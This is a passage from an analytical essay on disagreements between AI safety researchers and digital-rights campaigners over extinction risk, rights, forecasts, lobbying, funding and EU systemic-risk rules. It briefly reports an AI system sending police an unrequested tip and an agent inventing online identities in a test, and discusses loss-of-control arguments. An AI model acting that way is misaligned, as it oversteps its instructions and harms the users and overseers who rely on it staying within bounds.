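Both sides could accept the sentence "Anthropic's system sent the police a tip that nobody at Anthropic had asked for", because it identifies the responsible company without implying that anyone there had planned the tip. European law already works on this basis. To the extent that the two sides disagree over whether "the AI decided" excuses a company, their dispute is about wording, and rewriting the sentence resolves it.

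The empirical dispute is over the words "that nobody at Anthropic had asked for". Nobody yet knows how often systems do such things outside tests, whether retraining removes the tendency or only moves it elsewhere, or whether more capable models will hide it. If incidents become rare once companies configure their systems properly, the campaigner's description will be enough for most purposes. If incidents continue in well-configured systems and become more serious as models improve, people who refuse to talk about a system's goals will keep being surprised. Anthropic's altered transcript is a small piece of evidence for the second possibility, although the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

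Seth's warning about language is also an empirical claim, but it is about people. Researchers could test it by describing the same incident to mock juries in both vocabularies and comparing how much blame they assign to the company.

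## How to weigh rights against a chance of catastrophe

Suppose both sides agreed that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. They could still disagree about what a government may do to lower that chance, and which of its other duties it may neglect in the meantime. Many AI safety researchers would start by multiplying the chance by the number of deaths, while most digital-rights campaigners would first ask whose rights the government would restrict and whether it needed to. This is their main conceptual disagreement, and better measurements wouldn't resolve it.

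### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people therefore comes to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. In this example either everyone dies or no one does, so the figure is not a prediction, but it can be used to compare a gamble with a loss that is certain.

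The expected loss is far larger if future people count as well. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, even a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity will last another billion years, with ten billion lives per century, gives an expected 100 trillion future people. A 1 per cent chance of extinction then means an expected loss of a trillion lives, 12,500 times the earlier figure. Greaves and MacAskill consider 100 trillion far too low, because people might settle other planets or create conscious software, and their main estimate is 10^24.

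Applying this to AI safety spending, they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and guess that a well-spent billion dollars would prevent 1 per cent of the cases in which it would otherwise happen. Each $100 would save 100 lives on the estimate of 100 trillion future lives, and a trillion on their main estimate. Mosquito nets, their benchmark for doing good now, save one life for about $4,000.

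If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same assumptions give a cost of $12,500 per life, and the nets are cheaper. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the cost falls to $1,250 per life, which is cheaper than the nets, still counting only people now alive. The two cost the same per life when the chance is about 0.3 per cent. Longtermism therefore makes the most difference to people who think the risk is small.

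### Rights as limits

Some rights rule out an act however much good it would do. Philosophers call them side-constraints, a term from Robert Nozick, whom Loi and colleagues cite. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld such a right in 2006, when it struck down a provision of a 2005 law that allowed the air force to shoot down a passenger plane that hijackers were about to use as a weapon. Shooting down the plane might have saved more people than it killed, and the passengers would probably have died minutes later anyway, but the judges held that the state may not treat innocent people as mere objects in order to save others.

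Article 52 of the EU Charter allows limits on most rights. A limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and genuinely serve a public interest or protect other people's rights. It must be necessary, so it fails if a milder measure would work as well. It must also be proportionate, meaning that the burden isn't excessive for what it achieves. Judges do some weighing under this last test, but they don't reach it if the measure fails an earlier one.

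### A one-year halt, judged both ways

Suppose the EU is considering a one-year halt on training the largest AI models. In this example, with invented figures, the halt would lower the chance of AI killing everyone by one in 100,000, but it would also delay medical discoveries that would have saved 500,000 lives. If we count only people now alive, the halt saves 80,000 expected lives and isn't worth it. If it lowers the chance by one in 10,000, it saves 800,000 and is worth it. If we also count 100 trillion future people, even the smaller reduction saves a billion expected lives, so the 500,000 deaths from the delay no longer affect the answer.

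A court would accept that protecting life is a legitimate aim. It would then ask whether a European halt reduces the danger at all if the leading companies train their models in America, and whether compulsory outside testing would work as well. The companies could invoke their freedom to conduct a business, but European courts let legislators restrict that freedom considerably. The patients would have a weak claim, because it is hard to establish a right to a medicine that hasn't been discovered. So a court could uphold the halt even if the calculation went against it, the opposite of what either side might expect.

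If a government could achieve the same reduction by reading everyone's private messages, the calculation would change little, because lost privacy is hard to count and looks small beside 800,000 lives. The legal answer would probably be completely different, because in 2015, in the first of Schrems's cases, the EU's highest court held that giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to private life.

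The rights method still involves guesswork, because judging whether a halt is necessary requires some idea of how likely the catastrophe is and how much the halt would help.

### Guesses that look like measurements

AlgorithmWatch objects that expected-value arguments about AI present guesses as if they were measurements. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI come from asking experts about something that has never happened. Loi and colleagues complain that longtermists put these estimates into the same formula as probabilities measured over many trials, such as the chance that a coin lands heads.

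In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either, because errors about rare events barely affect it. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who is just as good but never gives any event a chance below 1 per cent, even if the true chance is one in a million. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart. They conclude that a government can't use such figures to justify restricting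 people's freedom, because reasonable people can reject them.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best of its kind, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts gave figures from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median among "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting political and economic events, was 0.38 per cent. That is close to the 0.3 per cent at which AI safety spending and mosquito nets were equally worthwhile, so a government's choice between the two could depend on whose guess it believed.

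Results also depend on who answers and what they are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a 2023 survey question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer from 1,321 AI researchers was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. The organisers of a public event at Harvard put a similar question to their self-selected audience, whose median answer was around 50 per cent.

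In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of a smaller catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.08 per cent chance by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 1 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe is therefore about how fast AI capabilities will advance, and the next few years should narrow that part.

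In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) suggests separating what experts know from what they don't. He imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. That person knows that at least one of the six sides has a star and that as many as four could. If they had to name a single probability of rolling a star, they might say one in three, which hides how much they don't know. Similarly, an expert who puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 25 per cent may have strong evidence that it is unlikely, or almost no evidence either way. Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. This would address much of AlgorithmWatch's complaint without giving up on numbers.

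### Dangers that take many steps

AlgorithmWatch also suspects that longtermists neglect dangers that take many steps to unfold. Human rights violations could erode democracy, and a weakened democracy could fail to cooperate with other countries, which could leave humanity unable to deal with an existential threat. Loi and colleagues consider this about as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI, though they admit that their suspicion of bias needs empirical research.

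Recent work counts against the suspicion, at least for the wider field. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and others, describes such a chain. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about democracy. The median expert saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks, including familiar present-day harms, on the same scales. Even assuming sensible countermeasures, they gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Three of the five were the centralisation of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. These estimates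 are guesses too, so a campaigner who welcomes them can't also reject all expert estimates for being guesses.

### Why many safety researchers don't need the trillions

Many AI safety researchers think there is a large chance that AI will cause human extinction, and that the danger is close. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50 per cent but gave no timeframe. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

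A 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone means 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. Even the Global Priorities Institute, which published Greaves and MacAskill's paper, says in *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* that worrying about catastrophe doesn't depend on longtermism. These personal estimates of the chance don't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, since none comes with a method an outsider could check.

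A parliament that leaves AI companies alone because nobody can calculate the risk of catastrophe is acting as if that risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that even a 1 per cent chance of billions of deaths would justify considering drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. They still reject restrictions on development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader pointed out below their essay that if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

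Digital-rights groups argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. But a company that trains a dangerous system exposes other people to a risk they never agreed to, and they can object on the grounds of their rights. Neighbours of a chemical plant can likewise object to it before anyone knows how often such plants explode. If the danger is real, a rights-based approach supports strict limits on AI companies, and AI safety researchers could use this argument more than they do.

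### Is dialogue impossible?

AlgorithmWatch's most serious objection is that expected value, as longtermists use it, always overrides the rights of people alive today. Human dignity has no natural unit, so it drops out of a calculation that includes trillions of lives. Loi and colleagues think genuine dialogue is impossible while such calculations dominate, because one framework "is designed to override the other".

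Greaves and MacAskill distinguish between which outcome is best and what people ought to do. They claim only that people should choose one of the best options for the far future if the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifices are comparatively minor and there are "no serious side-constraints". They allow, for example, that torture may be wrong whatever is at stake. A longtermist who accepts the condition about side-constraints can't use 10^24 future people to justify abolishing fair trials.

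The condition protects people less well when governments decide how to spend money. A ministry that moved staff from the Dutch redress scheme to AI safety research would not be torturing anyone, but the parents would wait longer. Greaves and MacAskill admit that their argument is less clear for decisions about how much a society should spend on the far future. European law is firmer. The Charter guarantees an effective remedy to people whose rights under EU law have been violated, so a government can't treat that remedy as just another item competing for funds. Loi and colleagues also object, more fundamentally, that Greaves and MacAskill still treat people as bearers of value to be added up rather than as ends in themselves.

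Longtermists also doubt parts of their own method. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but taking it almost certainly means the thousand die. They consider discomfort with such gambles one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail, though they tentatively conclude that it doesn't. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that the standard arguments establish a much more modest view than many longtermists hold.

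Some critics oversimplify the political dispute. The Future of Life Institute signed the 2021 civil-society statement, and AI safety groups have lobbied for binding rules on general-purpose models. Both facts are hard to reconcile with the claim, in a commentary published by the Brussels think tank CEPS (2024), that longtermists want "the opposite of an AI Act" that sets concrete rules for today's systems.

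*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved far towards the other, but they identified possible events before 2030 that ought to change their minds. This was a real dialogue, but an easier one than AlgorithmWatch has in mind, because everyone was already willing to argue in probabilities.

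The claim of impossibility holds for people who would let a large enough number outweigh any right, but it is too strong for the field as a whole. Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter, and are open to borrowing forecasting methods if these don't displace justice and autonomy. The AI Act already mixes the two approaches. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but bans some practices without requiring a case-by-case calculation of their benefits.

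### How European law already protects the future

Greaves and MacAskill point out that most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who haven't been born, and that governments plainly ought to act on it anyway. European courts and legislators have found ways to act without adding up future lives.

The oldest approach is the precautionary principle, which the EU treaties establish for environmental policy and the courts have extended to public health. It lets authorities act against a serious danger before scientists know how great it is. In 1998 the EU banned several antibiotics in animal feed because they might make human infections harder to treat. A scientific committee had seen no immediate risk from one of them, virginiamycin, but an EU court upheld the ban on it in 2002. The judges also ruled that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk based on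 conjecture. The Commission's guidelines add that precautionary measures must be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to review.

The principle requires something close to Lohn's evidence that a danger is plausible, but not an agreed probability. It could support rules on AI agents, since the British test in which an agent invented online identities is more than conjecture. It is much less certain that it could support a halt on superintelligence, because the evidence for the last steps of the control argument is still mostly theoretical. The principle also mostly permits legislators to act and seldom requires them to.

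Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in March 2021. Young people had challenged a climate law that set yearly emission limits only up to 2030. The court reasoned that the law would let Germany emit most of its remaining allowance of carbon dioxide by 2030, and that later cuts would have to be so severe that they could restrict almost every kind of freedom. It held that fundamental rights protect people against having such burdens pushed into their future. Parliament tightened the law within months.

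The rights at stake belonged to people already alive. The court said that unborn people have no individual rights yet, although the state has a general duty towards future generations. Under that duty, parliament must take account of reliable signs that serious or irreversible damage is possible, even while the science is uncertain.

Lawyers could try to extend this reasoning to AI, since a permanent loss of control over it would restrict future freedom more than any climate law. But the duty towards future generations comes from an article of the German constitution on protecting animals and the natural foundations of life, so it doesn't obviously cover software. The court could also work from an estimate of how much carbon dioxide Germany had left to emit, whereas nobody can say how much freedom a given amount of AI development would use up.

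The European Court of Human Rights took up the same problem in April 2024, in a case brought by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women. It held that the right to private and family life includes state protection from the serious effects of climate change on people's lives and health, and that Switzerland had violated that right. The association won even though the court rejected individual complaints from four of its members because they couldn't show that they were affected severely enough. A similar rule would suit digital-rights groups, which often act for people who can't prove what a system did to them. But the court tied its reasoning closely to the special features of climate change, including the strong scientific consensus on its causes.

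One of Switzerland's failings was that it had never set a carbon budget or otherwise quantified how much it could still emit. In this case, a human rights court wanted a government to calculate a limit so that judges and citizens could check whether it was doing enough. An association seeking the same from a government on AI would need a comparable quantity to measure, and surveys of experts' guesses don't provide one.

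## Whether extinction warnings serve the industry and crowd out present harms

Some digital-rights campaigners object to talk of extinction, however likely extinction is. Their distraction argument is that such talk draws attention, money or regulation away from harms that AI already causes. On 5 February 2025, days before an international AI summit in Paris, more than 100 organisations made this argument in a joint statement in Le Monde, *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025). The signatories, including EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and La Quadrature du Net, called future existential risks "a distraction" and pointed to present harms, such as welfare profiling in France, Denmark and the Netherlands, and an Austrian employment service's algorithm that would not direct women towards IT jobs.

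These examples show that present harms are serious, but not that anyone neglected them because of talk about extinction. The signatories also use the same reasoning to criticize work on biased software. They write that even if someone removed the bias from tools that predict reoffending, focusing on the tools would distract people from reforming prisons. Almost any subject can distract from another, so the argument needs evidence about what was neglected as a result. Evidence about newspaper readers doesn't show what happened to a law or a foundation's budget, and none of this evidence shows why people issue the warnings.

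### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on ordinary readers. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments conducted from February to June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics.

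Reading the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, compared with the control group, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, when they should have fallen if the headlines had crowded those harms out. The 0.12 rise could be due to chance, however, once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

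One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and about three of them would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for the number of tests, this result narrowly missed the threshold, at 5.1 per cent. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating rose slightly, which could easily be chance.

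The paper's title makes a slightly stronger claim than its text, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones.

Participants in the experiments could also express concern about every risk, because they rated each kind separately and a high score for one did not lower the others. Newspapers and parliamentary committees, by contrast, have to choose what to cover because front-page space and meeting time are limited. Reading five headlines over a few minutes also cannot reproduce three years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators'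 attention.

The few examples from institutions are mixed. The second International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy, which the first had covered. But Britain's House of Lords heard the warnings and told policymakers not to let apocalyptic fears distract them from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

### The AI Act and the companies' lobbying

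In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, argues that extinction warnings distracted lawmakers from present harms, as AI companies wanted. He begins with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Other industries copied them, and even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks. AI companies, he writes, do something new by advertising a future danger so large that present harms look small and only the makers of the technology seem able to control it.

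Kayser-Bril finds the timing suspicious. Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, and none of them paused. Commission documents from 2021 had not listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. Yet in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament, praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within months, by his account, pushed to water down much of the Act. He thinks the companies noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it, and he doubts that they planned this in a secret meeting.

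This argument is partly convincing, because Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the pause letter appeared. But Kayser-Bril attributes the extinction statement of May 2023 to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. A non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published it, and hundreds of others signed it too, many of them academics.

The history of the AI Act fits his causal claim poorly. Two weeks after the extinction statement, Parliament voted for the broad ban on biometric surveillance that EDRi's campaign had sought. The ban later shrank because national governments wanted exceptions for the police, which they had already put into their negotiating position in December 2022, months before the pause letter. In the speech that Kayser-Bril criticises, von der Leyen also urged lawmakers to adopt the Act as soon as possible. Her Commission's best-known attempt to weaken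 the Act, the Digital Omnibus, came more than two years later, and the Commission defended it as simplifying rules and helping European companies compete.

If rules on future dangers did displace rules on present ones, it probably happened in the last days of negotiation in December 2023. The negotiators settled the duties for general-purpose models during a session of about 22 hours. They then turned to police use of biometrics, and Parliament gave up much of its position. Exhausted negotiators who have to agree on a whole package may trade one part for another. Interviews with them could establish whether that happened here, but judging by their earlier position, the governments would probably have fought for the police exceptions anyway.

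#### What the companies lobbied against

Extinction warnings did little to help the industry escape regulation in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued for binding duties on general-purpose models. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico report, says FLI influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act and that Google and Microsoft were on the losing side. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), FLI makes a similar claim about its own role and calls the industry's voluntary commitments inadequate.

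OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for such systems with self-regulation, which suited the French AI company Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha. OpenAI, Google and Meta likewise opposed a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Anthropic decided, after amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Legislators passed it, but the governor vetoed it.

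Some in the industry now spend political money to oppose the warnings. Leading the Future is an American campaign fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) reported that one of its purposes was to counter the case for regulation made by well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. It held about $51 million in April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its leaders defend light regulation by pointing to competition with China. Executives have also used the distraction argument. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then in charge of Meta's global affairs, warned against letting speculation about the future crowd out nearer problems.

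A narrower version of Kayser-Bril's argument still holds. A company can gain from talk of extinction without wanting laws to prevent it, because the talk makes its product sound powerful and gets its executives invited to advise governments. OpenAI asked the EU in 2022 to regulate the technology lightly, then warned the public about it in 2023, which is the behaviour he describes. But under this version, AI safety groups are among the companies' opponents, since they ask for the binding rules that the companies resist.

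### Money

AI safety has much richer donors than European digital rights. The European AI & Society Fund pools money from foundations and passes it on to organisations such as EDRi. It has awarded €13.6 million in 27 countries since 2020, or roughly €2.5 million a year, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. A recent round of €1.8 million has to last its 14 recipients two years, as the fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* explains. EDRi's share is €120,000, and ten earlier grantees lost their support.

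The Future of Life Institute (FLI) alone gave away an average of about $14 million a year from 2023 to 2025, around five times the Fund's rate. Its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* show grants of $9.2 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024, and its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show $26.7 million. In 2025 FLI also spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, about twice what the Fund gives away in a typical year.

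Including 2022 in the comparison would be misleading. The gap looks far larger for that year because the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *2023 financial statement* records grants of $372.7 million, but much of this may have been a transfer to a related body rather than spending on research. FLI says it keeps part of an earlier gift as an endowment, yet its own net assets fell from $537 million to under $12 million that year, and a related foundation now provides nearly all its income.

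Neither organisation represents its whole field. The Fund's grantees named 41 foundations that support them, and FLI's grants aren't confined to Europe. AI safety also has other funders. Open Philanthropy lists a single grant of $2.6 million for computing power for AI safety research at Berkeley, more than the Fund gave its 14 groups combined. The Future Society, which works on EU rules, had a budget of almost €2 million in 2023, including €365,000 from FLI (LobbyFacts, *The Future Society*). In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund pledged $160 million to causes that included a lot of AI safety research, Fortune (2022) reported days after his company, FTX, filed for bankruptcy.

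None of this shows that digital-rights groups lost money to AI safety. For that to happen, a foundation would have to cut its support for one to fund the other, and the two fields mostly draw on different donors. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), a survey of grantees and foundations, found little contact between established European foundations and the newer ones built on technology fortunes. It also found that many grantees expected to cut back or stop their AI work without another grant. They were short of money partly because of the war in Ukraine, inflation and foundations that considered technology too complicated. Excitement over ChatGPT, however, was helping to persuade funders that AI mattered. The Fund later raised €10 million in eighteen months.

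#### The complaint about the Future of Life Institute

In the same survey, the Fund complained more sharply about FLI's influence. Writing in June 2023, three months after the pause letter, it said that FLI presents itself as a civil-society organisation and attends many of the same meetings as the Fund's grantees. It warned that many policymakers would take FLI's position for "the 'civil society view'" and overlook organisations that work on fundamental rights and with the communities AI affects. It also said that FLI was "largely funded by Elon Musk's foundation".

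The statement about Musk was probably true of FLI's early years, but it was out of date by then. Musk promised $10 million in January 2015, as Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reported, and the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show total contributions of only $13.5 million from 2014 to 2020. Alexander's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reports that the Musk Foundation gave another $4 million in 2021. But FLI received $670.5 million in contributions that year, so Musk's share was about 0.6 per cent.

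Nearly all the rest came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, values his gift at $665.8 million. He gave it in cryptocurrency, and FLI lost more than $200 million selling assets over the next two years, but what remained was still far more than everything Musk had given. In 2022, the last full year before the Fund's complaint, FLI took in less than $22,000 from all its donors.

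The mistake is understandable, because in March 2023 the EU's transparency register still listed the Musk Foundation as the main funder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI says in *Finances* that Musk provided seed money, that Buterin is its largest donor "by far" and has no role in its decisions, and that it takes nothing from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Buterin has since distanced himself somewhat from FLI. In CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he warns that big political campaigns about AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a backlash.

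FLI's funding is still hard for outsiders to follow. The German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), FLI's entry in the German lobby register, names one large donor for 2025, the Lightcone Foundation, which gave about €38.5 million. FLI's accounts list Lightcone as a related organisation whose board includes FLI's executive director. The money may well be what is left of Buterin's gift, but neither document traces it to him.

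The complaint about influence doesn't depend on Musk. An official who hears from FLI is hearing from an organisation that became rich through one very large gift and that no Dutch parent or welfare claimant elected. EDRi can at least say that it speaks for dozens of member organisations. But the Fund offers no example of an official who confused the two. The Fund's side also receives technology money, as its partners include an initiative of The Omidyar Group, which manages the philanthropy of eBay's founder.

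### Effective altruists in the AI Office

Now that the AI Act is in force, influence over its enforcement may matter more than access to meetings. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, written for the news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism. He adds that an agenda focused on catastrophic risk is gaining influence there and could affect how the EU regulates AI companies.

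People without a subscription can read only the summary of his article. It doesn't give the number of officials or explain what counts as a link, which could mean a career paid for by effective altruists or a weekend at one of their conferences. The public can't judge from the summary how serious the problem is.

Some connection was to be expected, because the AI Office's safety unit assesses dangers from the most advanced models, and effective altruists paid for much of the early training and research in that subject. A privacy regulator that hired lawyers from noyb would likewise get both their expertise and their opinions. The unit also doesn't take inspectors away from cases like the Dutch one, because national authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. Crowding out could still happen inside the unit if its staff investigated biological weapons and left discrimination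 by the same models to somebody else. Publishing officials' previous employers and grants, or a list of the risks the unit chooses to investigate, would let outsiders look for that.

### The TESCREAL critique

Another attack concerns the origins of the fear of superintelligence. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements they consider closely related. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, and extropians were an especially optimistic branch in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform the world, while cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through the universe. The R stands for the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, and the last letters stand for effective altruism and longtermism.

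Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a hope for technological utopia, and that they inherited ideas about improving humanity from twentieth-century eugenics. On this view, the people racing to build superintelligence and the people afraid of it belong to one tradition. Both treat its arrival as the most important event in history and think it warrants more money and power than ordinary problems do.

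The workshop whose organisers wrongly wrote that "doomers" welcome extinction brought the critique to 39C3, the Chaos Computer Club's 39th congress, in December 2025. A dispute at the congress had prompted the workshop. The congress organisers had accepted a talk by the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who had also spoken the year before, and then cancelled it after his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein became public. The workshop's hosts, the philosopher and former biologist Yogi Jaeger and a co-host who works in IT security, linked the TESCREAL movements to the libertarian right and to fascism. They compared belief in superintelligence to a religious salvation myth, with future machines in the place of God and the devil.

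They also wanted to discuss the influence of such ideas among hackers, so this was partly an argument within their own community. The event was small and lasted an hour, most of it set aside for discussion with the audience. The Chaos Computer Club's programme marks it as unrecorded.

The historical part of the critique is well supported. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which aimed to build a superintelligence. The critique is weaker as a description of everyone who now worries about AI. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton came to the subject after long careers in mainstream computer science. PauseAI and the companies both take superintelligence seriously, but that is a poor reason to group them together, because PauseAI wants to stop the technology that a transhumanist utopia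 would require.

The origin of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. The reinsurer Munich Re, which earns money by selling cover against storms, has warned about climate change for decades, and the climate is in fact warming. Critics who show that the fear of superintelligence grew out of science fiction and transhumanism still have to find a flaw in the control argument. The same applies to executives' motives. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He may have been sincere then and found the idea useful later, but neither affects how likely a powerful system is to escape control.

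Motives matter when people can't check the evidence themselves and have to rely on someone else's judgement, and much of the evidence about AI risk is held inside companies. The clearest example is Bankman-Fried, who led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic while his fund was promising money to safety researchers. He therefore stood to profit from one of the companies those researchers might have to criticise.

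FLI has a less dramatic conflict of interest that the argument over Musk has obscured. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been on FLI's board since the beginning and has given it money. In 2021 he also led Anthropic's first large funding round. When FLI published the first edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, in December 2024, Anthropic got the best mark, a C. An outside panel of experts set the grades, which is a sensible protection, and FLI says Tallinn is bound by the same conflict-of-interest policy as its other directors. A digital-rights group scrutinising FLI would learn more by asking whether he still owns part of Anthropic, and whether he leaves the room when the board discusses it, than by asking about Musk.

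## The dispute over what counts as a systemic risk in EU rules

The EU's Code of Practice is a better test of the distraction argument than headlines or budgets, because nobody knows what journalists and foundations would have done without the warnings. The Code's drafts were all public, and they had to cover both loss of control and discrimination and specify which risks AI companies must always examine. The March 2025 draft took discrimination off the compulsory list and left loss of control on it.

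The list matters because the AI Act defines systemic risk in a single sentence, and the Code turns that sentence into instructions. Most of the large companies have signed the Code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign.

### One definition, two readings

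Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either "due to their reach" or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the many products that other companies build on it.

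On the narrow reading, the words "specific to" mean that a risk counts only if it comes from something that the most advanced models can do and weaker ones can't. The risk from expert help with designing a pathogen would count, but the risk from sexist career advice would not, because small and old models give that advice too.

On the broad reading, a model's capabilities help determine whether the rules cover it, and its provider must then assess every large-scale risk it poses. A slight bias can therefore be a systemic risk if a hundred million people use the model, even though the bias is unrelated to the model's capabilities.

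The Act's text supports both readings. If any widespread harm counted, the words "specific to" would seem to add nothing. But the Commission can bring a model under the stricter rules because of its impact, and one of the criteria is how many people and businesses use it. It would be odd to regulate a model because it is widely used and then ignore the risks that come from that wide use. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 took too little computing power to meet the Act's threshold, but the AI Office could still designate it.

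One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) lists biological weapons and problems controlling AI as examples of systemic risks, alongside discrimination and harm to privacy. That favours the broad reading, but a recital can't override an article, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for good.

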